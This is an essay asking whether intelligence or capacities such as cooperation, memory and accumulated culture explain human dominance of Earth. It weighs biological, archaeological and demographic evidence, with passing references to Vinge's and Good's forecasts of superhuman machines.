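# What Defines the Human Era: Intelligence or Other Capacities Such as Perception, Deception, Memory and Cooperation

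## What the human era is and how a claim about its cause can be tested

The human era is the period in which humans, more than any other species, determine what happens on Earth. The usual explanation is intelligence. Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists have also proposed deception, memory, perception, cooperation, and culture accumulated over generations. People who expect machines to take over humanity's position usually base that prediction on what they think put humans there. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterward "the human era will be ended".

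Vinge did not define the era, but his comparisons make his meaning fairly clear. He likened the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He considered the physical extinction of the human race possible, but also described futures in which people, or beings much like them, survive in minor roles. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. In a slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote of "the passing of humankind from center stage". On this reading, the era could end while every human is still alive. Chimpanzees are already in that position. They feed and raise their young much as before, but human decisions mostly determine whether their forests remain standing.

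The human era is defined by how far the state of the land and of other species depends on what humans do. Humans need not be the most numerous species or have the greatest total mass. Ants outnumber people, and plants outweigh all animals combined.

### The size of human dominance

The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026), an opinion article from the news agency IPS, put the number at 8.3 billion, four times that of a century earlier. When farming began there were about 4 million people, according to *Circling the drain*, an article on the extinction crisis. The population has grown two-thousandfold since then, and most of that growth is recent. It rose from one billion to eight in barely two centuries, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*.

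Head counts are a poor way to compare species of very different sizes, so ecologists often use biomass, the total weight of all the animals in a group. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. Dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The wild mammal figure is the least certain of the three because researchers had population reports for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and modelled the rest. Still, Our World in Data judges that better counts would change the wild share by a few percentage points at most.

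The imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to Greenspoon's research centre, the Weizmann Institute in Israel.

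People also farm 4,800 million hectares, more than a third of the world's land, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) puts the share at 44% when glaciers, deserts and other barren ground are excluded, up from less than 4% a thousand years ago.

The area of land people use doesn't show how intensively they use it. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, therefore compared the plant growth left for other species with the growth that would occur if nobody used the land. They estimate that without land use, plants would have taken up 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020. People harvested 10.3 billion tonnes, including losses, and reduced plant growth by a further 1.4 billion tonnes by converting land to other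 uses. Together, these amounts equal 19% of the potential growth. On cropland, the share is 68%.

Movement is similarly lopsided. Milo (2025) compared animals by their total mass multiplied by the distance they travel. By this measure, human walking alone amounts to about six times the movement of all wild birds, wild land mammals and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined, and all forms of human travel together amount to about forty times as much.

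Energy is perhaps the most informative measure, because humans are unusual in how much of it they use beyond what their bodies need. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) put the world's energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), with 86% of it from fossil fuels. For a population of 8.2 billion, that averages about 2,300 watts per person, compared with the roughly 80 watts a resting human body uses.

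The anthropologist Marcus Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, set human energy use against that of other mammals. Across mammals, the energy *B* that a resting body uses rises with its mass *M* according to

*B* = *b*₀*M*^(3/4),

where *b*₀ is a constant. For a body going about its daily life the formula is the same, with a constant about three times as large. Human bodies fit the pattern well, and it makes little difference whether their owners hunt and gather or work in offices. Energy used outside the body does not fit it at all. In 2014 it averaged 3,600 watts per person across countries, from 200 in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar, and the Qatari figure is some 325 times what a resting body needs.

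In energy terms, humans have the bodies of ordinary mammals, and their extra energy use comes from fuels, machines and the arrangements for running them. People in Qatar use more than a hundred times as much energy as people in South Sudan, though they belong to the same species and have the same kind of brain. Qatar's offshore gas explains part of that difference, and a trait that all humans share cannot explain the rest.

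### When it happened

The dates below are approximate, and the earliest of them could move with the next excavation.

| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools (Lomekwi, Kenya) | 3,300,000 | before the species existed |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 100% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 4% |
| Writing | 5,000 | just under 2% |
| Industry | 250 | less than 0.1% |

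Humans have farmed for 12,000 of their 300,000 years as a species, or 4% of that time. Some sources, including *Circling the drain*, date the start of farming to 11,000 years ago, which makes the share 3.7%. Either way, humans lived by hunting and gathering for about 96% of their time as a species, and at the end of that period they numbered a few million.

At 25 years per generation, the species has existed for some 12,000 generations, including about 480 since farming began and ten since industry began. Natural selection can change a species somewhat in 480 generations but very little in ten, so a new inborn ability is very unlikely to have caused the industrial part of the rise.

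Different measures of human power suggest different dates for when its growth began. Our World in Data puts the total mass of land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million 10,000 years ago, and links the long decline of wild mammals to the spread of humans across the planet. If that is right, foragers were already changing animal populations before farming began. The early totals are uncertain, however, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for largely ignoring this. Farmland, by contrast, spread mostly within the last thousand years. Humans and their animals matched wild mammals in total mass only around 1850, and world energy demand has grown six-fold in the past 75 years. Explaining how foragers hunted large mammals does not by itself explain steam engines, so anyone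 making a claim about the cause of the human era should say which of these increases it covers.

### The candidate capacities

Hamilton collects more than a dozen traits that anthropologists list as making humans unusual, including art, institutions, an odd diet, sharing with non-relatives, and the care of children by people other than their parents. Most of the argument about human dominance concerns six capacities.

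- *Intelligence* is an individual's ability to solve new problems and reach goals in many kinds of situation, apart from what it has been taught.
- *Deception* matters here mainly as tactical deception, which means using a normally honest signal or act to mislead another individual to one's own advantage. The proposal is that rivalry of this sort made minds sharper.
- *Memory* covers several things. Episodic memory is memory of particular past events as one lived them. Working memory is the small amount of information that a person holds in mind while using it. External memory consists of records outside the brain, such as writing.
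- *Perception* is taking in information about the surroundings through the senses. Its advocates usually add the skilled movement that perception guides.
- *Cooperation* is acting together, or at some cost to oneself, for a benefit that others share. One influential version rests on shared intentionality, the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for forming joint goals and attending to things together, each knowing that the other does.
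- *Accumulated culture* depends on social learning, that is, learning from others by watching them, copying them or being their pupil. It becomes cumulative when the knowledge improves over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

Language is not listed separately because it serves several of the listed capacities. People use it to plan together, teach, lie and keep records.

The definition of intelligence above is narrower than everyday usage. Psychologists have never settled on one meaning. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews a century of proposals, from Charles Spearman's single general factor to theories with seven or more separate abilities. The most useful distinction here is the one Raymond Cattell drew in 1943 between fluid and crystallized ability. People use fluid ability to solve problems for which prior knowledge helps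 little, and crystallized ability for tasks that draw on what they have learned, such as vocabulary tests. The definition above is close to fluid ability. If intelligence included everything a person has learned, accumulated culture would be part of it, and nobody could ask which of the two caused the human era.

### One person's ability and a society's

People can also confuse what an individual can do with what a community can do. Someone who opens a tin of tuna relies on steelmaking, marine engines, refrigeration and food sterilisation, and very probably could not supply any of them. Pothos and Widdows borrow the phrase "community of knowledge" from Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman for this dependence on other people's knowledge. They hold that humanity's unparalleled achievements rest on enormous communities of this kind, which were made possible by language, above all written language.

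Other animals also achieve more in groups than they could alone. Ants lay chemical trails that lead the colony to food, and African wild dogs divide up roles in a hunt. But no other species does this to nearly the same extent as humans. "Humans reached the Moon because they are intelligent" can therefore mean either that individual humans are good at solving problems or that a society of about 200 million people, with libraries, factories and taxes, solved the problem of getting there. The second is plainly true, but it leaves open how much individual ability contributed.

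Defenders of individual intelligence can fairly reply that only creatures with minds of a certain quality can build such a society. They may well be right, in which case humanity's rise required individual intelligence. But being required is only one of the things people mean when they say that a capacity defines the era.

### What "defines" can mean

The weakest claim about a capacity is that the human era could not have come about without it. Many things are necessary in this sense, including lungs and fresh water.

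A different claim is that the capacity sets humans apart from other animals. A trait can do that without having any consequences. For example, humans are the only apes with a chin, but no one has linked the chin to the rise of farming.

Historians and archaeologists more often look for the event that started the rise in human power. It could have been a change in the environment rather than in people. Farming appeared around the time the last ice age gave way to a warmer and steadier climate, so the change in climate may be part of the explanation.

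Finally, a capacity may sustain human dominance now, however that dominance began. The skill of extracting and burning fossil fuels does this, but people were growing wheat about ten thousand years before the first steam engines. Much of modern life would also stop without writing, but writing came some 7,000 years after farming, so it cannot have led people to start farming.

One capacity might be the right answer in all four senses, but it need not be. Distinguishing the senses matters for forecasts about AI. Vinge's only analogy for what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence was the rise of humankind, so he was arguing from how the human era started. Whether machines could displace humans depends at least as much on what keeps humans dominant now.

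### Three tests

The difference test is whether humans have much more of a capacity than other animals. Researchers can run it directly by giving people and animals the same task, but it is hard to say how much more is enough. Pothos and Widdows name four ingredients, besides language, in achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories: invention, complex inference, self-awareness and having a body. They find all four in other animals and conclude that human intelligence does not differ in kind from that of many of them. But a difference of degree might be enough to explain the human era if a modest advantage compounds over time. Comparing people with living apes also makes the jump look more sudden than it was, because Neanderthals and the other human species are extinct.

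The timing test is whether a change in the capacity came before the growth of human power. It is harder to apply because archaeologists must infer mental capacities from skulls, tools and camp sites. Failing it also does not necessarily rule out a capacity that stayed constant, since a constant ability to invent could produce slow and then rapid growth, just as savings grow faster over time at a fixed interest rate. But anyone who explains the last 12,000 years by an ability that is 300,000 years old has to say what accumulated in between, and whatever accumulated is then also a possible cause.

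The removal test involves taking a capacity away and seeing whether human power disappears. Nobody can do this to a whole species, so researchers study people who have lost a capacity through injury and groups cut off from their society's knowledge, or they use thought experiments. The result depends heavily on whether they imagine removing the capacity from one person or from everyone, and in the distant past or today.

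A small piece of algebra shows why removal alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose that human power *P* is the product of individual ability *A* and a stock of shared knowledge *K*:

*P* = *A* × *K*

Setting either factor to zero sets *P* to zero, so both pass the removal test, and it is pointless to ask which of them matters more. Growth between two dates is another matter:

*P*₂ / *P*₁ = (*A*₂ / *A*₁) × (*K*₂ / *K*₁)

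If *A* stayed the same and *K* grew a thousandfold, the growth of *K* accounts for the whole increase. The same formula can compare humans with chimpanzees at a single date, with the two species replacing the two dates, but here *A* may differ greatly and account for much of the difference. The questions "Why humans and not chimpanzees?" and "Why the last 12,000 years and not the 288,000 before them?" can therefore have different answers. The model is crude because it leaves out the effect of *A* on how fast *K* grows, as in the savings account example.

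Upright walking is an easy trial case, since few people now propose it as the cause of human dominance. It does well on the difference test when humans are compared only with other apes, none of which habitually walks on two legs, but badly when the comparison includes ostriches, which also walk on two legs.

Upright walking came too long before the growth of human power to explain it by itself. Footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania show that human relatives walked upright about 3.7 million years ago, roughly 300 times as long ago as the first farms. Several upright species appeared and died out in the meantime without becoming dominant, so some later change must have made the difference.

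The effect of removing a capacity depends on when it is removed. A person who cannot walk today can run a laboratory or a government, and a society in which nobody could walk would be in difficulties but would still have its tractors and power stations. If human ancestors had been unable to walk upright four million years ago, however, they would have needed their hands to move around. They could have carried less and might never have come to depend on tools, so the human era might never have begun. Upright walking may therefore have been necessary for the rise of humans, but it does not explain why that rise came when it did or what keeps humans dominant today. The same could be true of intelligence or any of the other proposed capacities.

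## The case for intelligence, from Darwin to the present

Charles Darwin (1871), in *The Descent of Man*, called humans the most dominant animal that had ever appeared on Earth. He attributed this dominance to their intellect, their habit of aiding and defending one another, and their bodies, especially their hands. He gave the most weight to intellect, which he credited with producing language, weapons, traps, rafts and the use of fire. People used fire to make tough or poisonous roots edible. Darwin traced these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so his explanation already included several capacities that later writers contrasted with intelligence.

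He also held that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. His theory needed this, because natural selection builds by small, useful steps and could hardly have produced a mind that had nothing in common with an ape's. Darwin argued that the gap in mental power between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human, and that animals of every intermediate grade fill the wider gap. If he was right, a fairly small difference between minds had enormous results, and anyone who argues that intelligence defines the human era has to explain how.

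Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it could not explain the human brain. He argued that selection gives an animal only what it needs. A forager could have managed with a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's, he wrote, yet foragers have brains hardly inferior to a philosopher's. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. Darwin replied that he could not understand Wallace's argument, since foragers' weapons, traps and boats showed what they needed their brains for. Few biologists accept Wallace's conclusion today, but it is still hard to explain why people had the capacity for algebra long before they invented it.

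### Trying things out in the head

After Darwin used intelligence to explain the past, the British mathematician I. J. Good used it in 1965 to predict the future. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

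His argument assumes that the quality of a design depends mainly on the designer's intellect. But engineers design computers in companies with thousands of employees, using tools and methods that other companies developed. A machine slightly smarter than the cleverest engineer might therefore not design better computers than the industry does.

Vinge added a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variant in the world by whether it survives and reproduces. Humans can run "what-if's in our heads" and discard bad ideas before anyone dies trying them. Vinge thought this let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. As a hypothetical example, if a small mammal that breeds once a year needs a hundred generations to evolve thicker fur, and a cold person needs a week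 to think of a coat and sew one, the person is about 5,200 times faster.

Vinge thought intelligence was more than speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. That is hard to reconcile with Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree, unless some differences of degree are large enough to put whole subjects beyond an animal's understanding.

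Testing an idea mentally is also only as reliable as the thinker's model of the world. Physicians bled their patients for some two thousand years because their model of the body was wrong, and thinking harder about it did not correct it. People still have to test most ideas in the world and remember the results. The comparison has nevertheless been influential, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued from much the same premise.

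### The cognitive niche

Vinge covered the idea in one paragraph. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore had developed a fuller version in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) extended it in *The cognitive niche*. A niche is, roughly, the way a species makes its living. Tooby and DeVore proposed that humans make theirs by working out causes and effects and by acting together.

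Their argument starts with food. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism, which would be better off keeping it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour or stealth, and plants, which can't run away, evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve better weapons and livers that break down the poisons. This favours stronger defences, and the arms race continues over many generations, with neither side getting far ahead.

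Humans can invent new ways to get food within a single lifetime. A hunter who understands how a deer moves can dig a pit on its path. A cook who learns that soaking removes the poison from a root can eat the root that winter. Other species can respond only through natural selection, which is too slow to produce a defence against the pit or the soaking.

Pinker illustrates this with an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon saw among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon rainforest. Armadillos live several feet underground in burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects that gathers nowhere else. They lit material from old termite nests at one entrance because it burns slowly and gives off heavy smoke. The smoke showed them the other entrances, which they sealed. Then they lay with their ears to the ground and dug where they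 heard movement. After they had dug several empty holes, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened for the knot and marked the spot. They found the armadillo on the next attempt.

This kind of skill takes a long time to acquire. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan measured food production among hunter-gatherers and found that men did not bring in as many calories as they ate until they were 18. Their output peaked at 32, stayed level until 45 and declined gently until 65. At 20, a man was at his physical peak but well short of his peak as a hunter. Pinker takes this as evidence that hunting depends more on knowledge than on strength. He thinks it also helps explain why humans have such long childhoods and lives.

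The niche also accounts for the range of places where people live. The Inuit have some bodily adaptations to cold, but they were able to settle the Arctic mostly because of parkas, kayaks, igloos and harpoons. The theory also predicts that animals with no experience of human hunters should suffer badly when hunters arrive. Pinker cites the belief that prehistoric people drove many large animals extinct whenever they first entered an ecosystem. Researchers still debate how much climate contributed to these extinctions on the continents, but the human role is clearer on islands. New Zealand's moas, flightless birds of up to 200 kilograms, had survived every earlier change of climate but disappeared within a few centuries of the first Polynesian settlement.

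Pinker's version may not be a theory of intelligence alone, because the niche has three parts: technical know-how, cooperation with people who are not relatives, and grammatical language. Each makes the others more valuable. For example, language lets people trade know-how while giving up almost nothing, since a person who teaches someone to fish still knows how. The armadillo hunt fits this description well. Several men had to work together, and Pinker himself says that some of the reasoning came down from earlier generations and some was improvised on the spot. Someone who thinks cooperation or accumulated culture explains human power could use the same hunt as evidence.

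Scholars disagree over whether intelligence or culture comes first. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, because reasoning, cooperation and communication bring obvious advantages that ordinary natural selection can act on. Advocates of cultural evolution reply that people reasoning alone rarely solve problems as hard as the ones foragers face.

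Pinker proposed testing the theory with genes. If selection shaped human intelligence, language and sociality, then genes that affect them should carry statistical traces of it. He cited *FOXP2* and *ASPM*. Mutations in *FOXP2* impair speech and grammar, and the human version of the gene differs from the great apes' in two places. Mutations in *ASPM* cause abnormally small brains. The evidence from *FOXP2* has since weakened, because Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018) found no sign of recent selection on the gene in a broad sample of living people, and Neanderthals carried the same two changes. Even clear selection on such genes would show only that the abilities were useful, which hardly anyone doubts, and not that they produced the human era.

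In answer to Wallace, Pinker suggests that people think about abstract subjects using mental machinery that evolved for reasoning about space and force. In English, a messenger can go from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance can go to Fred, a light can go from green to red and a meeting can go from three to four. Children extend spatial words in mistaken ways that they cannot have learned from adults, such as asking for reading "behind the dinner". The machinery works for abstract subjects because the same logic applies. If an object has moved from X to Y, it is now at Y and no longer at X. Likewise, if Michael has given something to Lisa, it is now hers and no longer his. A mind that can reason this way, and can combine such thoughts into longer ones, could in principle do science without having evolved for it. Pinker adds that most people find science hard, as we would expect if they are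 using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

### Brains and neurons

If intelligence sets humans apart, the brain should show some trace of the difference. Darwin linked the large human brain to human mental powers but denied that anyone could gauge the intellect of two animals, or two people, by the volume of their skulls. He pointed to ants, which do remarkable things with a brain smaller than a quarter of a pin's head.

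The crude measures do not put humans first. Elephants and several whales have heavier brains. As a share of body weight, the human brain comes to about one part in 40, according to Popular Science's *What does brain size have to do with intelligence?*, against one in 78 for bottlenose dolphins and one in 125 for dogs, but some small mammals reach one in ten. Researchers therefore turned to the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for its size. In the version that the psychologist Harry Jerison made standard,

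EQ = *E* / (0.12 × *M*^(2/3)),

where *E* is brain mass and *M* body mass, both in grams. A person of 65 kilograms should have a brain of about 195 grams by this formula and has one of about 1,350, which gives an EQ of 7. Popular Science puts the human figure at 7.4 and the dolphin's at 4 or 5.

Humans have the highest EQ, but EQ is a poor guide to how well animals think. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) tested which brain measure best predicted general problem-solving ability in monkeys, apes and lemurs, using estimates of that ability they had derived from many published experiments. *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a Phys.org news report on the study, reports that absolute brain size was a better predictor than brain size corrected for body size.

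Taken literally, that would make elephants cleverer than people. Deaner acknowledged the problem in Grand Valley State University's announcement of the study. He thought some correction for body size was probably necessary, because a bigger body takes more nerve signals to run, but that correcting completely was almost certainly a mistake. He also said he and his colleagues had data on too few species to settle the matter.

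*A farewell to EQ*, a 2021 preprint, proposes a smaller correction for body size. It compares males and females of primate species in which the sexes differ greatly in size, assuming they are about equally clever, so that any difference in their brains reflects the work of running a larger body. On this basis, brain mass rises with body mass to the power 0.27, rather than Jerison's 2/3, so doubling body mass adds 21% to expected brain mass instead of 59%. The resulting scores fit primates' performance in experiments better than EQ does, and the preprint advises against using EQ at all.

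The comparison between humans and elephants depends heavily on the exponent. A five-tonne elephant weighs about 77 times as much as a person and has a brain about 3.4 times as heavy. With an exponent of 2/3, its brain should be 18 times as heavy, so its score is a fifth of the human one. With 0.27, its brain should be 3.2 times as heavy, so the two species score about the same. The smaller exponent comes from primates and may well be wrong for elephants. But a measure that varies this much with the exponent gives only weak support to the case for intelligence.

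Counting neurons avoids some of this trouble. The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that come from neurons and counts them in a sample. The figures in the table are hers, except those for the pilot whale. The gorilla figures are estimates based on brain size, and the elephant figures come from a single animal.

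| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no count | 37 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly 98% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex, which mammals use for reasoning and planning, among other things, has about a third as many neurons as a human's. Herculano-Houzel thinks this is probably why elephants are not smarter than humans. The pilot whale, a large dolphin, is harder for her to explain. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) counted neurons in thin slices of tissue and estimated that it has 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel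 has argued, based on the brains of whales' land relatives, that the true number should be far lower. Until somebody counts whale and human neurons by the same method, it will also remain uncertain whether humans have the most cortical neurons.

Her other finding is less disputed. When rodents evolve bigger brains, their neurons also get bigger, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than brain size. In primates, the neurons stay about the same size. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of some 35 kilograms, whereas a human brain with that many weighs 1.5 kilograms. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, and somewhat under twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla's. These comparisons favour Darwin's view that the difference between humans and other animals is one of degree.

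### General ability and relations between relations

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) reports that the great majority of studies that looked for such a factor within or among groups of primates found one, and that researchers have also identified it in rodents. On this evidence, general intelligence is not unique to humans.

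However, a factor found by comparing species need not be the same as one found by comparing individuals, and what it measures depends on which measures researchers include. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) counted reports of innovation, tool use, eating foods that are hard to extract, learning from others and tactical deception in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for about 65% of the variation. They called it general intelligence, but two of the five measures are social learning and deception, which other theories treat as alternatives to intelligence. Species that are good at one of these things tend to be good at the rest, so comparisons among primates cannot easily show which of them mattered.

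The strongest claim that humans differ in kind from other animals concerns reasoning about relations. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli accept that many animals notice relations they can see, such as two objects being alike, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. People do this whenever they use an analogy. "The heart is to the body as a pump is to a plumbing system" compares two roles, so the heart need not look like a pump.

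A standard experiment gives an animal a pair of identical shapes, say two circles, and then a choice between two squares and a triangle with a cross. The two squares are the right answer only because they stand in the same relation to each other as the circles do. A few chimpanzees had passed this test before 2008, mostly after their trainers had taught them to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". Penn and colleagues doubted that passing required any idea of a relation, because an animal could simply compare two quantities. It could register how much variety each display contains, none in the circles and none in the squares, and match the amounts.

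Later experiments made the gap look narrower. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson (2011) let 29 baboons try the task on touchscreens, and six learned it after many thousands of trials. Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows only to match items that were identical in colour, shape or number. The crows then chose correctly from the start when given pairs that matched only in their relation. The variety explanation can also account for most of these results, so they have not refuted Penn and colleagues. But the explanation is so flexible that few tasks with simple pairs could count against it.

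A chimpanzee that has a token for "same" can represent that relation with an object it can see, and can then compare relations by comparing their tokens. People use words in this way, and they learn the words from other people. If that is how humans come to reason about relations so readily, then part of what looks like superior individual intelligence is something each child learns from others.

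### Difference, removal and timing

Intelligence passes the difference test, at least when humans are compared with other living primates. Humans have larger brains and more cortical neurons, and no other animal uses analogies as freely. The size of the lead is unclear, because adults in experiments have had decades of schooling and conversation, and toddlers do about as well as chimpanzees on many physical problems. Comparisons with living animals also cannot explain why Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as those of modern humans, did not become dominant. Darwin himself remarked on the large capacity of the first Neanderthal skull.

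Brain injuries give a limited version of the removal test. John Duncan and colleagues (1995) studied three people with frontal lobe damage who still scored high on a conventional intelligence test, which draws heavily on what people have learned. They scored more than twenty points lower on a test of fluid ability, which is close to what intelligence means here. They knew about as much as before, but their everyday lives were in disarray. The test is limited because each of them lived among people who could fill in for them.

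If everybody lost fluid ability at once, farmers could still sow by routine and power stations could run until something unfamiliar broke. But nobody could deal with a new crop disease or redesign a failing part, and the decline would probably be quick. If the loss had come a million years ago, there would have been no routines to rely on. So human power depended on intelligence at the beginning and still does. That makes intelligence necessary, but the case of upright walking showed that being necessary does not make a trait the explanation.

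Timing is the hardest test for the claim that intelligence defines the human era. Three million years ago, human ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres. By 300,000 years ago, the brains of *Homo sapiens* were about three times as large, roughly their present size. The ancestors of modern humans remained fairly rare throughout that expansion, and nobody farmed for almost 290,000 years afterwards. The philosopher Kim Sterelny (2011), in *From hominins to humans*, examined a related puzzle, the long delay between the first people with modern anatomy and the first who behaved in recognisably modern ways.

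One reply is that human brains kept changing after they stopped getting bigger. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change around 50,000 years ago made fully modern thought or language possible. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018) found that the human braincase gradually became rounder after its volume had stopped growing, and that its shape reached the range seen in people today between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the rounder shape made people more intelligent. Sterelny objects to theories of a sudden breakthrough because many supposedly modern skills appeared before the proposed breakthrough, and some disappeared after it. Even if the change came as late as 35,000 years ago, the first farms appeared 23,000 years later.

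Pinker expects a more gradual change. In his account, know-how, language and cooperation evolved together from the first upright, group-living, meat-eating ancestors, grew more complex through the later species and "exploded" in modern humans. This fits the long growth of the brain and the early extinctions of large animals, but his account explains little about why farming and industry came when they did.

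The better reply is that innovations compound slowly at first, as savings do. Population figures give a rough check. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, puts the human population of 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand. If it was 300,000, it doubled about every 15,000 years to reach 4 million at the start of farming. It then doubled about every 1,500 years to reach one billion around 1800, and has doubled about every 75 years since.

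Compounding at a fixed rate does not produce these numbers. If the population had gone on doubling every 15,000 years, there would be about 7 million people today. The rate of growth itself has to rise. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) offered a simple way for that to happen. Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something in any year, that everyone can use the invention afterwards, and that inventions determine how many people the land can feed. More people then means more inventions, and more inventions means more people. The growth rate of the population *P* is proportional to *P* itself:

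(1/*P*) × d*P*/d*t* = *cP*

With a constant *c*, a population of 4 million grows at 1/250 of the rate of a population of a billion. Growth is almost invisible for a long time and then very fast, although nobody has become cleverer. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. By 1500, the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The inhabitants were all one species with the same kind of brain, and in the model, the ranking results from differences in population size.

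This answers the objection that intelligence came too early. But *c* combines how often a person invents something with how much of what people invent survives and spreads, and the population record can't separate the two. A species of brilliant loners whose discoveries died with them would have a *c* of nearly zero. Because intelligence stays constant in this model, it can help explain why the growth happened to humans and not to gorillas, but it cannot by itself explain the timing.

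### Klotz and the choice of yardstick

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that dominance is what needs explaining. Klotz, of Stuttgart's media university, thinks this choice already favours intelligence, because humans measure success by technology and control of the environment, both products of general intelligence, and then find that general intelligence is the key to success. A cheetah that could reason about evolution might likewise conclude that speed is the most valuable trait.

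Klotz proposes a measure that does not depend on intelligence, namely how long a lineage lasts. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, have existed for about three billion years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Neither has anything like general intelligence. Intelligence did not help in the great extinctions either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about 76% of species died out, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many things and to live in burrows or water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Humans have developed several ways to destroy themselves. They took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He concludes that the value of general intelligence is an open question, and that even a well-behaved artificial general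 intelligence might inherit the same tendency to endanger itself.

Klotz's point is a fair warning against treating dominance as merit, but it doesn't explain what produced the human era, which is about who determines what happens on Earth, not who has been here longest. Horseshoe crabs, for example, outlasted the dinosaurs, but their numbers now depend heavily on how many of them people catch for bait and for their blood, which drug companies use to test injections for bacterial toxins. Klotz's example of cyanobacteria supports a stronger argument than the one he makes. They changed the atmosphere and thereby altered the conditions for nearly all later life, so organisms can transform a planet without intelligence.

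The comparison of ages is also uneven, because cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs are lineages of many species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. If lineages are compared, humans belong to the vertebrates, which are older than horseshoe crabs. If species are compared, a mammal species typically lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is too recent to judge by that standard.

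Humans have existed for 300,000 years, which is too short a time to reveal much about whether intelligence helps a species survive. Suppose that a species faces the same risk of extinction every year and lasts *L* years on average. The chance that it is still alive after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*). For an ordinary mammal, with *L* at one million, the chance of surviving 300,000 years is 74%. For a species that lasts ten times as long on average, it is 97%. Because about three out of four ordinary mammal species would survive as long as humans have, human survival is very weak evidence that intelligence protects a species and no evidence that it harms one. Klotz lists long-lived lineages as a challenge to intelligence, but the challenge is weak because, as he accepts, the record is too short for conclusions and comparing humans with lineages that happen to have survived introduces a bias.

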